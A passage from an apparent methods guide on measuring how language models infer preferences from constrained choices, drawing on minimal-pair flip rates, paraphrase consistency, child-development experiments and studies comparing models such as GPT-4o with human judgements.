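Subtracting N shows when a model flips after any edit, even though such a model scores perfectly on deciding changes. It also helps in less extreme cases. If two models both flip after 70% of deciding changes, but one flips after 5% of neutral changes and the other after 60%, only the first is responding mainly to the deciding fact.

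The subtraction is only approximate, because an accidental flip can also cancel a correct one. Suppose a model responds to the deciding fact in a share r of pairs, and wording independently reverses its answer in a share N of all pairs. Then:

D = r(1 − N) + (1 − r)N, so r = (D − N) / (1 − 2N)

If D is 70% and N is 20%, subtraction gives 50 points, while r is 83%. The formula for r assumes that wording disturbs the model equally after both sorts of edit. This may not be true, so a tester should report D and N as well as any figure derived from them. Flip rates don't measure whether the new answer is right, so a switch to "prefers curry" when the curry runs out would still count towards D.

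Neutral flips can be common. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) changed names or the way numbers were written in 677 school mathematics problems, and three small open models changed between 28.8% and 45.1% of their answers. A model that changed its answers this often on stories about Maya could have a D of 40% without understanding anything about option sets.

Some flips happen even when nothing in the text changes, since many models choose their words partly at random. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured this by asking four models each question several times, both in the same words and in different ones. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B switched between right and wrong in 6.6% of comparisons between repeated answers and 17.2% of comparisons between different wordings. Rewording caused more switches than repetition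 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. Repeating each item therefore lets a tester separate the effect of a neutral edit from randomness.

One neutral change per item can give a fair average but will miss many fragile items. When Thakur and colleagues used all their rewordings, about 13 per problem, answers switched between right and wrong at least once on 67.2% of problems. Using a single rewording revealed only 30% of these problems, and using five revealed 74%. For the same reason, a "worst case" score, which counts an item as right only if the model gets every version right, drops as the tester adds versions. If each neutral change had an independent 5% chance of causing an error, 20 of them would cause at least one error on 64% of items.

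### How many errors come from wording alone

A model might fail a pair because it does not understand the deciding fact, or because it does not understand the way that fact is worded. To separate these two causes, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human rewordings of 1,000 reasoning problems, each with two possible answers.

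In a quarter of the problems, the task was to choose which of two events better explained how a story got from its beginning to its end. In the rest, it was to judge whether a new fact made a conclusion more or less likely. For example, if a woman throws a bowling ball, learning that it fell in the gutter makes a strike less likely. The writers saw the whole problem and reworded only the part that decides the answer. They could add small details if the logic stayed the same, so "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". One of the researchers checked every rewording.

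Their measure, paraphrastic consistency or P_C, is the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, then:

P_C = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] over all problems

Two models can both be 80% accurate but have different P_C. If one gets every wording right for 80% of the problems and every wording wrong for the rest, its P_C is 1 and wording plays no part in its errors. If the other gets four out of five wordings of every problem right, its P_C is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and all its errors depend on wording.

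Real models fall in between. The probability that a model gets one wording wrong and a second one right is (1 − P_C)/2. Dividing this by the overall error rate gives the chance that another wording would have turned an error into a correct answer. Dividing it by A(1 − A), where A is accuracy, gives the share of the variation in correctness that comes from wording. The last two columns below apply these formulas to the published results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that the researchers trained on each task:

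| Problems | Accuracy | P_C | Variation due to wording | Errors another wording would correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a story | 81.5% | 86.3% | 45% | 37% |
| Scenes from photo captions | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% | 32% |
| Everyday events | 77.9% | 87.1% | 37% | 29% |
| Social rules | 87.8% | 91.9% | 38% | 33% |

About a third of RoBERTa's errors were due to the particular wording it was given. For DeBERTa, a later model, the share was 35% to 45%. A tester who sees a model fail one pair about Maya should therefore try the same pair in other words before concluding that the model ignores option sets.

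A model can be highly consistent without being accurate. A simple word-counting model had a P_C of 100% on the story problems but an accuracy of 52.4%, barely better than chance. RoBERTa was also very consistent after training on 5% of the examples or fewer, because it gave the same answer to everything. It became less consistent as it learned to tell the cases apart.

Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether cue words explained the inconsistency. They trained a second model on the new fact alone, without the scene or the conclusion. Any problem it could solve probably contained a cue word. The full model was inconsistent both on problems the second model could solve and on those it could not, so cue words were not the whole cause. The same check works for pairs about behaviour. If a model can tell which version is which from the edited phrase alone, the phrase needs rewriting.

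On three of the four groups of problems, RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written rewordings than on human ones, which were more varied. A tester who uses software to write the neutral changes may therefore underestimate N.

RoBERTa and DeBERTa are far smaller than current models, so the one-third figure may not hold for them. But in newer results from Faghih and colleagues, rewording still changed the correctness of GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1-mini's answers more often than repetition did.

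### Graded answers

Many tests use ratings instead of a choice between answers. A tester could turn the ratings into yes or no and count flips, but this would discard the size of the change. Suppose people's confidence that Maya prefers soup drops from 88% to 50% when the curry is gone. A model whose confidence drops from 88% to 84% has moved in the right direction, but by only 4 points instead of 38.

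Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short descriptions of behaviour and edited a few words, sometimes a single letter, to change the meaning. Of 374 people, some rated the originals and others rated the edited versions, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both. On the originals, the models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's (0.97 to 0.99). The edits moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points per item, but the models' by only 0.42 to 1.25.

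Three of the items, with the ratings of GPT-4o-mini, show different ways of departing from the human shift:

| Edit | Human rating | Model rating | Model shift ÷ human shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting an elder's beard to "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 | 0.02 |
| Setting traps for stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 | 0.59 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers → notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 | 1.47 |

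A ratio of 1 means that the model's rating shifted as much as people's did, 0 means that it didn't change, and a negative ratio means that it shifted in the opposite direction. The model's rating barely changed for the beard story, shifted less than people's for the traps, and shifted more than people's for the copied notes. If the tester counted only flips between "ethical" and "unethical", the first two results would look like the same failure and the third would not show up as one. For neutral changes, where the human shift is close to zero, the ratio is meaningless, so the tester should report the model's shift in points.

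Schröder and colleagues included no neutral edits for comparison, so part of the shift in each model's answers may have been a reaction to any change of wording. Some of their edits were also strange, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", although they told both people and models to take odd wording at face value. The models they tested are now old, but the direction of an effect can still be easier to match than its size. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects from a survey experiment, but the size of the effects varied from model to model.

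### When people disagree

Suppose Maya's manager tells her to take the soup. Asked what Maya likes, 60% of people say there is no way to tell, and 40% say she prefers soup. The simplest policy is to count the majority answer as correct. This treats a 60–40 split like a 99–1 split, and a model that sides with the 40% scores zero.

Scoring a model against the majority answer can also make it look more human than it is, because a majority vote smooths out individual quirks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with three human coders and found that the models generally agreed more with the coders' majority answer than with individual coders. For a fair comparison, a tester should also measure how well one person agrees with the majority of the others.

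The tester can also keep all the answers and compare their distribution with the model's. This requires a suitable measure and either a probability from the model or many repeated answers from it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses one measure for whether the model expects disagreement on the right items and another for how close its percentages are. Both are necessary because a model can predict the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority, as it would if 20% of people said that Maya prefers soup and it predicted 80%.

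The tester can also exclude disputed items, which leaves a clean set of correct answers but makes the test easier. Tang and Qu looked at pairs on which one judge rejected the intended answer but most of the others accepted it. Ten small open models scored 13.7 points lower on these pairs than on the rest. Dropping every item with a dissenting judge would therefore remove many that most people can answer but that are harder for models. The number of disputed pairs also depends on the cut-off. At most half of the judges support the intended answer on 19 English pairs, and fewer than three-quarters support it on 50. The tester should fix the cut-off before seeing any model's answers.

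Marking disputed items and scoring them separately is safer than excluding them. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) does this for hate speech, where a phrase may be acceptable in one group and offensive in another. Excluding disputed items would be especially misleading for pairs that test coercion, since people often disagree about how much being ordered to do something excuses or explains doing it.

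Even the full distribution doesn't show who gave which answer. A 50–50 split could mean that everyone is unsure, or that two cultures hold clear, opposite views. In the second case, the manager's instruction might be a deciding change for one group and close to neutral for the other, so no single D or N would describe the model's performance. The tester can record where the judges come from and score the model against each group separately, if each group has enough judges to show a stable view.

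## Experiments on people: when a choice is taken to show a preference

Psychologists were building pairs like Maya's lunches long before anyone tested language models with them. They act out a scene in front of children, or tell it as a short story, and vary one circumstance, such as whether a second toy is within reach or whether the person can see it. A tester can learn from their results which changes people treat as decisive. Most of the participants are children, because the researchers want to know at what age people begin to make these judgements, so a tester can't simply use the answers as a reference for adults.

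### Taking the worse toy

Almost anyone would take the better of two toys, so an observer learns more about a person's preferences when they take the worse one. In *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (Pesowski, Denison and Friedman, 2016), children heard stories in which a character takes a worse toy instead of a better one. Three- and four-year-olds were more likely to conclude that the character preferred the worse toy if the character took it than if the character took neither toy.

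The researchers then added a physical obstacle to the story, so that a constrained choice could be compared with a free one. From age five, children were less willing to infer that the character preferred the worse toy when the character could not get to the better one. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2022) point out in *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices* that the unavailable toy was larger and more colourful, which may have helped the children notice what the character was missing.

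In a final experiment, Pesowski and her co-authors compared three kinds of constraint. Children and adults disagreed about which ones matter:

| Constraint on taking the better toy | Children aged 5 and 6 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Physical obstacle | Allowed for it | Allowed for it |
| Ownership | Allowed for it | Did not allow for it |
| Ignorance | Had difficulty seeing why it matters | Allowed for it |

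The adults' answer about ownership is surprising. If the last plate of curry in the canteen belongs to a colleague, an honest Maya can't take it, just as she couldn't if it had sold out. Adults who read her lunch as they read the toy story would still conclude that she prefers soup, perhaps because they think she could have asked for a share. Ownership was a deciding change for the children but a neutral one for the adults, so a tester who writes such a pair can't know which it is without asking the right group.

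### The same five toys from different boxes

Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, varied the proportions of the options, whereas an obstacle removes an option completely. They tested 72 preschoolers, according to Education Week (2010). Each child watched a squirrel puppet look into a box and take out five red discs. The puppet did the same thing every time, but the box held only red discs for some children, half red discs and half blue flowers for others, and 18% red discs for the rest.

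The experimenter then put out a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and asked the child to pick the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time, so a child who guessed would pick the puppet's toy an average of 0.67 times out of 2. The children's averages, from Lucas and colleagues, appear below beside the chance of drawing five red discs in a row blindly from a large box.

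| Red discs in the box | Chance of five in a row by luck | Times children picked the puppet's toy, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 3% | 1.29 |
| 18% | 0.02% | 1.67 |

The less likely the draw was to happen by luck, the more often children took it as a sign of what Squirrel liked. An observer like Ben, who ignores the available options, would have given the same answer for all three boxes.

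The noisy-rational model predicts this order. Suppose that either a red disc is worth 2 to Squirrel and a flower 0, or both are worth 0. In the box with 18% red discs, a squirrel who likes them takes one on each draw with probability

0.18 × 7.39 / (0.18 × 7.39 + 0.82) = 0.62

and takes five in a row with probability of about 0.09. An indifferent squirrel does so with probability 0.0002. The five discs are therefore about 480 times as likely if Squirrel likes them. The same calculation gives a factor of 17 for the half-and-half box and 1 for the box with nothing but red discs.

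Toddlers also take the contents of the box into account. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes a second experiment, in which children aged 18 to 24 months watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box. That kind made up either 18% or 82% of the toys in the box, and the adult played happily with the five toys in both versions. The toddlers inferred a preference for that kind only when it was scarce. Five random draws from the 82% box would all be that kind about 37% of the time, so chance could easily explain the adult's selection. The adult's pleasure and the run of five identical toys were the same in both versions, so neither can account for the difference in what the toddlers inferred.

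Children can also combine choices from different option sets. In *Preschoolers' Understanding of Graded Preferences*, Hu, Lucas and colleagues (2015) showed 31 preschoolers a duck puppet that chose object A over object C five times out of five, and object B over object C seven times out of ten. The puppet never had to choose between A and B. Of the 31 children, 25 said that it liked A more, even though it had picked B more times. The less consistently the puppet had chosen an object, the fewer children said that it would prefer that object to a new one: 24 did so for A, 19 for B and 12 for C. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* notes that work by Jern and colleagues has since supported a similar model of inference with adults in more complex settings.

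### When the person's taste differs from the observer's

An observer can often guess someone's preference correctly by assuming that the person shares his own. Lucas and colleagues discuss an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik that used two scenes to detect this shortcut. An adult tasted raw broccoli and crackers in front of infants, most of whom preferred the crackers. In one scene the adult enjoyed the crackers and was disgusted by the broccoli, and in the other the reactions were reversed. The adult then held out a hand and asked for some food.

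| What the adult enjoyed | Infants of 14 months who offered it | Infants of 18 months who offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Crackers | 72% | 76% |
| Broccoli | 12.5% | 69% |

If the researchers had used only the adult who liked crackers, the two age groups would have looked almost the same. That scene is like an ordinary day in Maya's canteen, when Ana and Ben agree. The broccoli scene separates infants who respond to the adult's taste from those who offer what they like themselves.

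A visible reaction can also compete with the choice as evidence of a preference. In *Five-Year-Old Children Integrate Jointly Across Probabilistic and Social Domains*, Balakrishnan (2012) had a puppet pick the rarer or the more common toy from a jar and say either "yay!" or "yuck!" each time. She concluded that the 64 children, aged three to five, used both cues. The evidence that emotion had an effect is weak, because each version had only 16 children and the overall difference between happy and disgusted puppets was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The study is still a good reason to leave sighs and smiles out of a pair meant to test option sets.

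### What the person can see

Luo and Baillargeon (2007), in *Do 12.5-month-old infants consider what objects others can see*, turned to ignorance. Infants watched a woman repeatedly reach for object A while object B stood nearby. The infants could always see both objects, but the woman's view of B varied:

- **Transparent screen:** she could see B through it, and the infants took her reaches to mean that she preferred A.
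- **Opaque screen:** she could not see B, and the infants did not infer a preference.
- **Opaque screen, with B placed there by the woman herself:** she could not see B but knew about it, and the infants again inferred that she preferred A.

With only the transparent and opaque screens, the infants might have been following a crude rule such as "objects behind a solid screen don't count". That rule can't explain why their reading changes when the woman has put B behind the same opaque screen herself. Their reading depended on whether she knew about B. A tester can use this design for the canteen by hiding the curry behind a pillar in two versions and having Maya carry it there in only one.

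One-year-olds managed this even though the five- and six-year-olds in the toy stories had trouble with ignorance, but the tasks were very different. The older children had to follow a story and answer a question about it, while researchers usually judge what infants expect by how long the infants look at a scene. An observer may respond to a fact in one kind of task and overlook it in another, so comparing people with a model is safest when both answer the same question about the same material.

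### Unable, unwilling or busy

People also distinguish between someone who won't do something and someone who can't. Behne, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello tested this in 2005 by having an adult hand toys to infants and then fail to hand one over. Sometimes she was unwilling and teased the infant with the toy, and sometimes she was unable, for example because she dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months reacted more impatiently when she was unwilling, but infants of 6 months did not. The infant got no toy in either case, so the older infants must have been responding to something about how the adult failed.

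A better-known experiment on the same theme has proved much harder to interpret. Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 27 infants of 14 months a woman who switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead (described in Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*). Some infants saw her with her hands free on the table, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands tried the lamp with their foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen the blanket.

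Gergely and his co-authors explained this by arguing that even preverbal infants take constraints into account when they interpret an action. If the woman used her head although her hands were free, infants would infer that using the head had some advantage. If her hands were busy, they would infer that she had to use her head, and infants with free hands would have no reason to copy her.

But the blanket changed the woman's posture as well as whether her hands were free. Infants who bend down to a lamp usually rest their hands on the table to keep their balance, as the woman did when her hands were free. Paulus and colleagues argued in 2011 that infants copy an action more readily when it matches a movement they can make themselves. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) examine this proposal in a commentary, *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*.

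Paulus and colleagues separated posture from busy hands by having the woman hold a ball in each hand and rest the balls on the table. Her hands were busy, so infants who reasoned about constraints should rarely have copied her. But infants copied her most often in the two versions with her hands on the table, empty or holding balls. In another experiment, the researchers mounted the lamp so that infants could reach it with their heads without leaning on their hands, and the difference between the versions disappeared.

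The blanket may also have distracted the infants. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* describes a test of this idea. Putting two red smiley faces on the table made infants copy much less, even when the woman's hands were free. Giving infants five minutes to get used to the blanket raised copying to about 70% when her hands were busy.

Heimann and colleagues repeated the experiment with 63 children, in a laboratory and in familiar places such as the child's home, and found no difference. The woman was copied by 12 of 26 children when her hands were visible and by 17 of 37 when a blanket covered them. But the experimenters left out the shivering and the remark about being cold, which might be how an infant understands why the hands are busy, so the result does not decisively refute the original finding. A separate experiment with 34 infants had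 also found nearly the original pattern, with 65% copying the action when the hands were free and 24% when they were busy.

The head touch is therefore weak evidence that infants reason about constraints, and the toy and screen experiments are a better guide. It is still a useful warning for anyone who writes minimal pairs, because the blanket looked like a single edit until the version with the balls showed that it might have been several.

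### Constraints that people know about and ignore

Someone can notice a constraint on a choice and still fail to consider it when judging what the chooser prefers. Amemiya and colleagues tested this with 133 children aged 5 to 12, who watched three girls at three schools each pick a toy. The last girl, Cody, had to pick one because her teacher said so. In half of the conditions, a circle toy was on a low shelf and a triangle toy was on a high shelf that Cody couldn't reach. In the others, the shelf held only the circle toy. Cody took the circle, and the experimenter asked whether she liked it more than the triangle.

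Some children had earlier watched the first two girls choose freely between two toys, and others had watched them face the same constraint as Cody. Children who had seen free choices had 4.29 times the odds of mentioning Cody's constraint when they explained their answer, which would raise a 50% chance to 81%. They were also less likely to say that Cody preferred the circle, mainly when the triangle was on the high shelf, and this effect was greater for older children.

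The experimenter checked that children knew which shelf each girl could reach, or which toys were there, and they answered correctly 99% of the time. Ignorance of these facts therefore can't explain the differences. Many children didn't connect the facts to what Cody liked.

Amemiya and colleagues suggest that people overlook constraints that never vary. In research they cite, adults explaining a dust explosion tend to blame a dropped cigarette in a warehouse, where dust is normal, but the powder at a music festival, where smoking is normal. A high shelf that limits every girl is normal in the same way as the warehouse dust, so children look for the cause in the girl instead.

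This finding makes it harder to decide whether to show judges one version of a pair or both. Judges who have just read about Maya choosing between soup and curry may be more likely to notice the empty tray in the next story. If the model then sees only the story with the empty tray, the judges and the model are answering under different conditions.

Some children who thought that Cody liked the circle toy said that she could have asked the teacher for help. Amemiya and colleagues reply that a preference is still generally unwarranted, since Cody might like both toys equally and take the one that is easier to get. The noisy-rational model makes both positions clearer. Suppose Maya has to pay some extra cost for the curry, such as a long queue, and an observer starts out undecided about which dish she prefers, with the same values of 2 and 0 as before:

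| Cost of getting the curry | Probability that Maya prefers soup, once she takes it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.53 |

A child who thinks that asking the teacher is easy will see the other option as easy to get, and can reasonably draw a fairly strong conclusion about preference from the choice, while a child who takes "cannot reach" literally can't. The two may reason equally well and disagree only about how hard it was to get the item on the shelf. A tester who wants one correct answer has to state how hard the alternative was to get and whether the person could have asked for help.

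The wording of the question also affects children's answers. Amemiya and colleagues found in pilot work that children did not hold back from inferring a preference when asked which toy the girl liked more, so the researchers instead asked whether she liked the chosen toy more than the other. They also cite work by Garvin and Woodward in which children drew different conclusions depending on whether the task was about what made someone happy or what that person got.

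### Choices that fit a stereotype

Children are also less likely to allow for a constraint when a choice fits a gender stereotype. *Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice* describes an experiment in which 246 children aged five to ten considered choices that were either stereotypical, such as a girl playing with a doll, or gender-neutral. Most children took a stereotypical choice as evidence of a preference even when the girl or boy had no alternative. Five- and six-year-olds ignored constraints about equally often for both kinds of choice, but nine- and ten-year-olds did so more often when the choice was stereotypical.

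What the children believed before they saw any choice could explain part of this. Suppose an observer is already 90% sure that a girl prefers a doll to a truck. By the formula used for Maya, seeing her choose the doll freely raises the observer's confidence to about 99%. If the doll is the only toy available, the observer's confidence stays at 90%. The observer has accounted for the constraint correctly but would still answer "yes" both times when asked whether she prefers the doll. Yes-or-no answers therefore can't distinguish this observer from one who never considers constraints.

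The same problem would arise if Maya's dish matched a stereotype about her nationality. A tester can address this by asking another group what she probably likes before they learn what she chose, and by collecting ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. This shows how much of the final judgment came from the choice. The stereotype may still be inaccurate, and a model that answers as people do on such items may have learned it along with the reasoning.

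### Attitudes inferred from essays written to order

Adults make a similar mistake with coercion. Jones and Harris's readers inferred that essay writers partly held the view the exam question had required them to argue. Prior beliefs about students can't explain the 21-point gap between the estimates of those who read the favourable essay and those who read the hostile one, because those beliefs would have been about the same in both groups.

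Psychologists use the term "fundamental attribution error" for the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and give too little weight to the situation. Whether this is always an error is open to dispute. Amemiya and colleagues cite a paper by Walker, Smith and Vul whose title calls the tendency rational in an uncertain world. It could be rational if, for example, an observer is not sure how binding an order was.

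When Maya takes the soup because her manager tells her to, the assumed penalty for disobedience leaves the probability that she prefers soup at 0.53. Now suppose the observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the manager doesn't mind what she eats. A soup lover would then take the soup with an overall probability of 0.96, and a curry lover with a probability of 0.65, so the probability that Maya prefers soup rises to 0.60. The observer is right to raise it, because an order that might not be enforced is weaker than one that certainly will be.

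This defence applies to Jones and Harris's readers only if they doubted the instruction. It is more convincing in everyday life, where an observer rarely knows how much pressure someone was under. In a written test, the author can remove most of the doubt by saying what would happen to anyone who disobeyed.

### Choosing between what people conclude and what they should conclude

These experiments leave a tester with two possible standards for a correct reading: what people do conclude (the human reference), and what they ought to conclude from the facts in the story, given stated assumptions about how people choose. The two usually agree when adults judge a story in which the curry has sold out, but they can differ over orders, ownership, stereotypes and constraints that everyone shares.

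Whether a model is scored against people or against a strict reasoner can reverse its result. In Jones and Harris's experiment, removing the writer's choice halved the gap between the estimates for the two essays. A model might match people on the freely chosen essays but give both assigned essays the same estimate because it treats them as uninformative. Its gap would shrink to zero, twice the reduction seen in people. Scored against people, the model overreacts to coercion by a factor of two, though its response is exactly right by a strict reasoner's standard.

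The right standard depends on the purpose. To predict how colleagues will interpret Maya's lunch, a model needs to reproduce their habits of interpretation, including the bad ones. If the aim is to order lunch for Maya, the model needs to distinguish what she likes from what she chose because she was told to. The same choice of standard arises with blame, where people's judgments can depend on how an action happened to turn out.

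The second standard, what people ought to conclude, also requires assumptions. Whether Cody's choice reveals anything depends on how hard the high shelf was to reach, and whether Maya's obedience reveals anything depends on how strict her manager is. A tester who uses this standard therefore has to publish these assumptions with the items, just as a tester who uses human judgments as the reference has to say who the judges were and what they saw first. Human judgments are worth collecting in either case, because the tester can use them to find the items on which the two standards differ and score those separately. A model then doesn't lose points for avoiding a human mistake or gain them for repeating one.

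## Experiments on models: inferring preferences from choices

Comparing a language model with people on questions like the one about Maya's lunch requires adults' judgments of many choices, with the available options varied in a controlled way. Jern and colleagues collected such judgments in 2017, and Liu and colleagues gave the same task to five language models in 2024. The best model's inferences about preferences came very close to people's, but the same models predicted people's actual choices poorly.

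### Ranking 47 choices

In this task, an observer sees which of several groups of items another person takes. There are five kinds of item (A, B, C, D and X), and the group the person takes always includes X. The observer knows nothing about what the items are worth to that person, and so can judge only from the make-up of the groups. Participants ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X.

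Suppose the items are candies. Three choices show the logic:

- **{X} with no alternative.** This is the last soup in the canteen. Taking it reveals nothing about how X compares with the other candies.
- **{X} over {A}.** The person gave up A to have X, so she probably prefers X.
- **{X} over {A, B}.** She gave up two candies for one, so X is probably worth more to her than A and B together.

In a second version of the task, the items are electric shocks, and liking X means minding it less than the other shocks. A person who takes shock X instead of both A and B might well do so to avoid a second shock, even if X hurts more than either of the others. Adding an item to the rejected group therefore strengthens the evidence that the person likes X when the items are candies, but weakens it when they are shocks.

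The noisy-rational model gives the same pattern. Suppose each candy is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to the person, each shock is equally likely to be worth −1 or −3, and a group is worth the sum of its items. The table shows the probability that X has the better of its two possible values:

| Choice | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| {X} with no alternative | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| {X} over {A} | 0.69 | 0.69 |
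| {X} over {A, B} | 0.78 | 0.57 |

An observer who follows the rule "the more she turned down, the more she likes X" will rank these candy choices correctly but the shock choices incorrectly.

People's rankings of the candy choices correlated at 0.98 with those from a model of this kind. For shocks, the best such model reached 0.93. The rankings differed slightly in some cases. For example, if a person takes {X, A} over {A, B} and {A, C}, she gets A whatever she chooses. A cancels out in the formula, so this choice is exactly as informative as {X} over {A} and {B}. People ranked it slightly lower on average, so the shared candy seems to make a small difference to them.

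Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo could not put 47 choices in order at once. They instead showed each model two choices at a time, asked which was the stronger sign of liking X, and ranked the choices by how many of these comparisons each one won. With 47 choices there are 1,081 possible pairs. The researchers shuffled the candies, groups and pairs to keep the order of presentation from influencing the result, and ran every model with and without an instruction to reason in writing before answering. These are the rank correlations with people:

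| Model | Candies, with reasoning | Candies, without | Shocks, with reasoning | Shocks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

Written reasoning made a large difference to every model. Without it, GPT-4o's candy ranking correlated more strongly with the improbability of the choice (0.77) than with people's ranking (0.65). Improbability is a simpler quantity that can roughly indicate preference, because a person who gives up a lot for X has made an unlikely choice. But an unlikely choice can reveal little about X, for instance if X came in a group with A and the person may have wanted A.

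On the shocks, where people depart further from the rational models, GPT-4o with reasoning was closer to people (0.87) than to the best rational model (0.74). Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may use some of the same rules of thumb as people, but did not test this.

A high rank correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because one badly misread choice hardly lowers it. If a model put 46 of the 47 choices in the same order as people but ranked the remaining one, say {X} with no alternative, 22 places too high, its correlation with people would still be 0.97. The model would fail the constraint contrast central to the canteen example, but a tester would discover this only by scoring that pair separately.

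### Why matching people's readings is not the same as knowing people

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to predict choices in 9,831 gambling problems from a public collection, each answered by at least 15 people. Such a problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so someone who always maximises the expected payout takes it, but many real people take the $5.

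When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "always take the higher expected payout". People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. The predictions of the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, followed the rule much less closely (0.57), so the more capable models overestimated people's rationality more. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers became less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

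These results are consistent with each other because people also overestimate how rational others are. In the ranking task, people interpreted the choices almost as if the person making them were perfectly rational. A model that makes the same assumption will agree with them, so comparing the model with people can't reveal an error that both make.

Rankings also don't depend on how much noise an observer expects. With the usual values for soup and curry, an observer who sets β to 1 predicts that Maya will take soup 88% of the time, and one who sets it to 3 predicts 99.8%. Both would rank the three candy choices the same way, so the ranking task can't show which of them is right about Maya.

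Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should separate two aims, matching what people expect of each other and matching what people do, and perhaps train a separate model for each.

Liu and colleagues ran the ranking task in April and May 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from 2025 or 2026. Models have improved so much since then that the scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. The explanation for the scores may still apply, since a more capable model can also learn people's flattering view of each other.

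### Twelve Tenits over eleven Tanas

A more recent experiment, also on models from 2024, suggests that good rankings in one task do not guarantee sensible readings in another. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchanged one to one. In one version, people had preferred 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas and made three similar choices. In another, they had preferred 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas.

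This small change in the amounts should matter a great deal. People who take 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas give up money to have Tenits, so they must like Tenits for some other reason. People who take 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas may just want more money and have no preference between the currencies, though their choice does rule out a strong liking for Tanas.

The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. They took the fixed sum more often when it was in the currency people had chosen, and the effect was similar in size whether or not people had given up money for that currency. In the version where the choice revealed little, GPT-4o's written answers interpreted the choice as a preference for the chosen currency every time. As in Ben's mistake about the soup, the answers reflected what people took but not what the alternative was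 worth.

The wording may partly explain the result. Both versions stated that people "tend to treat them differently" and described the choices with the word "prefer", which suggests a real preference regardless of the amounts. Human readers might also infer a preference from this wording. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test any, so the experiment shows a departure from strict logic but does not show whether the models differ from people.

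### What happens when the learner has the wrong option set

The researchers gave the language models a list of the options, but a system that learns by watching people has to infer what the options were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who gave the example of the peanut shopper, simulated a robot that infers them wrongly. They measured its regret, which is how much worse it serves the person after learning with the wrong option set than after learning with the right one.

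One case takes place on a grid with patches of lava and a goal square. The simulated person wants to reach the goal, which is worth 2, and dislikes both lava and delay. She shows the robot a route, and the robot infers from it what she cares about. Because she thinks of the goal as the place where a route ends, she considers only routes that finish there, and the best of these is long and crosses some lava. The robot assumes that she also considered a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. It therefore takes her choice as evidence that she does not mind lava much. The robot's beliefs end up far from the truth, and its regret is 0.666, a third of the value of the goal.

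The worst errors occur when the options the robot assumes the person had overlap only partly with her real ones, and the best option is one she didn't have. In one example, the person has two bad routes and shows the one with slightly less lava. Among the routes the robot assumes she could have taken, hers is the longest and has the most lava, so the robot infers that she likes long routes and lava, the reverse of the truth. Average regret for errors of this type was 2.06, and in one case it reached 24.7. The average was only 0.23 when the best option was again one she didn't have but the robot's set included all her real options. The set then includes at least one real option worse than the one she chose, so the robot can't infer that she chose the worst option.

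The median regret was zero for every type of error, because the robot's mistaken beliefs usually led it to the same behaviour as correct ones. Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same thing from either option set and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other.

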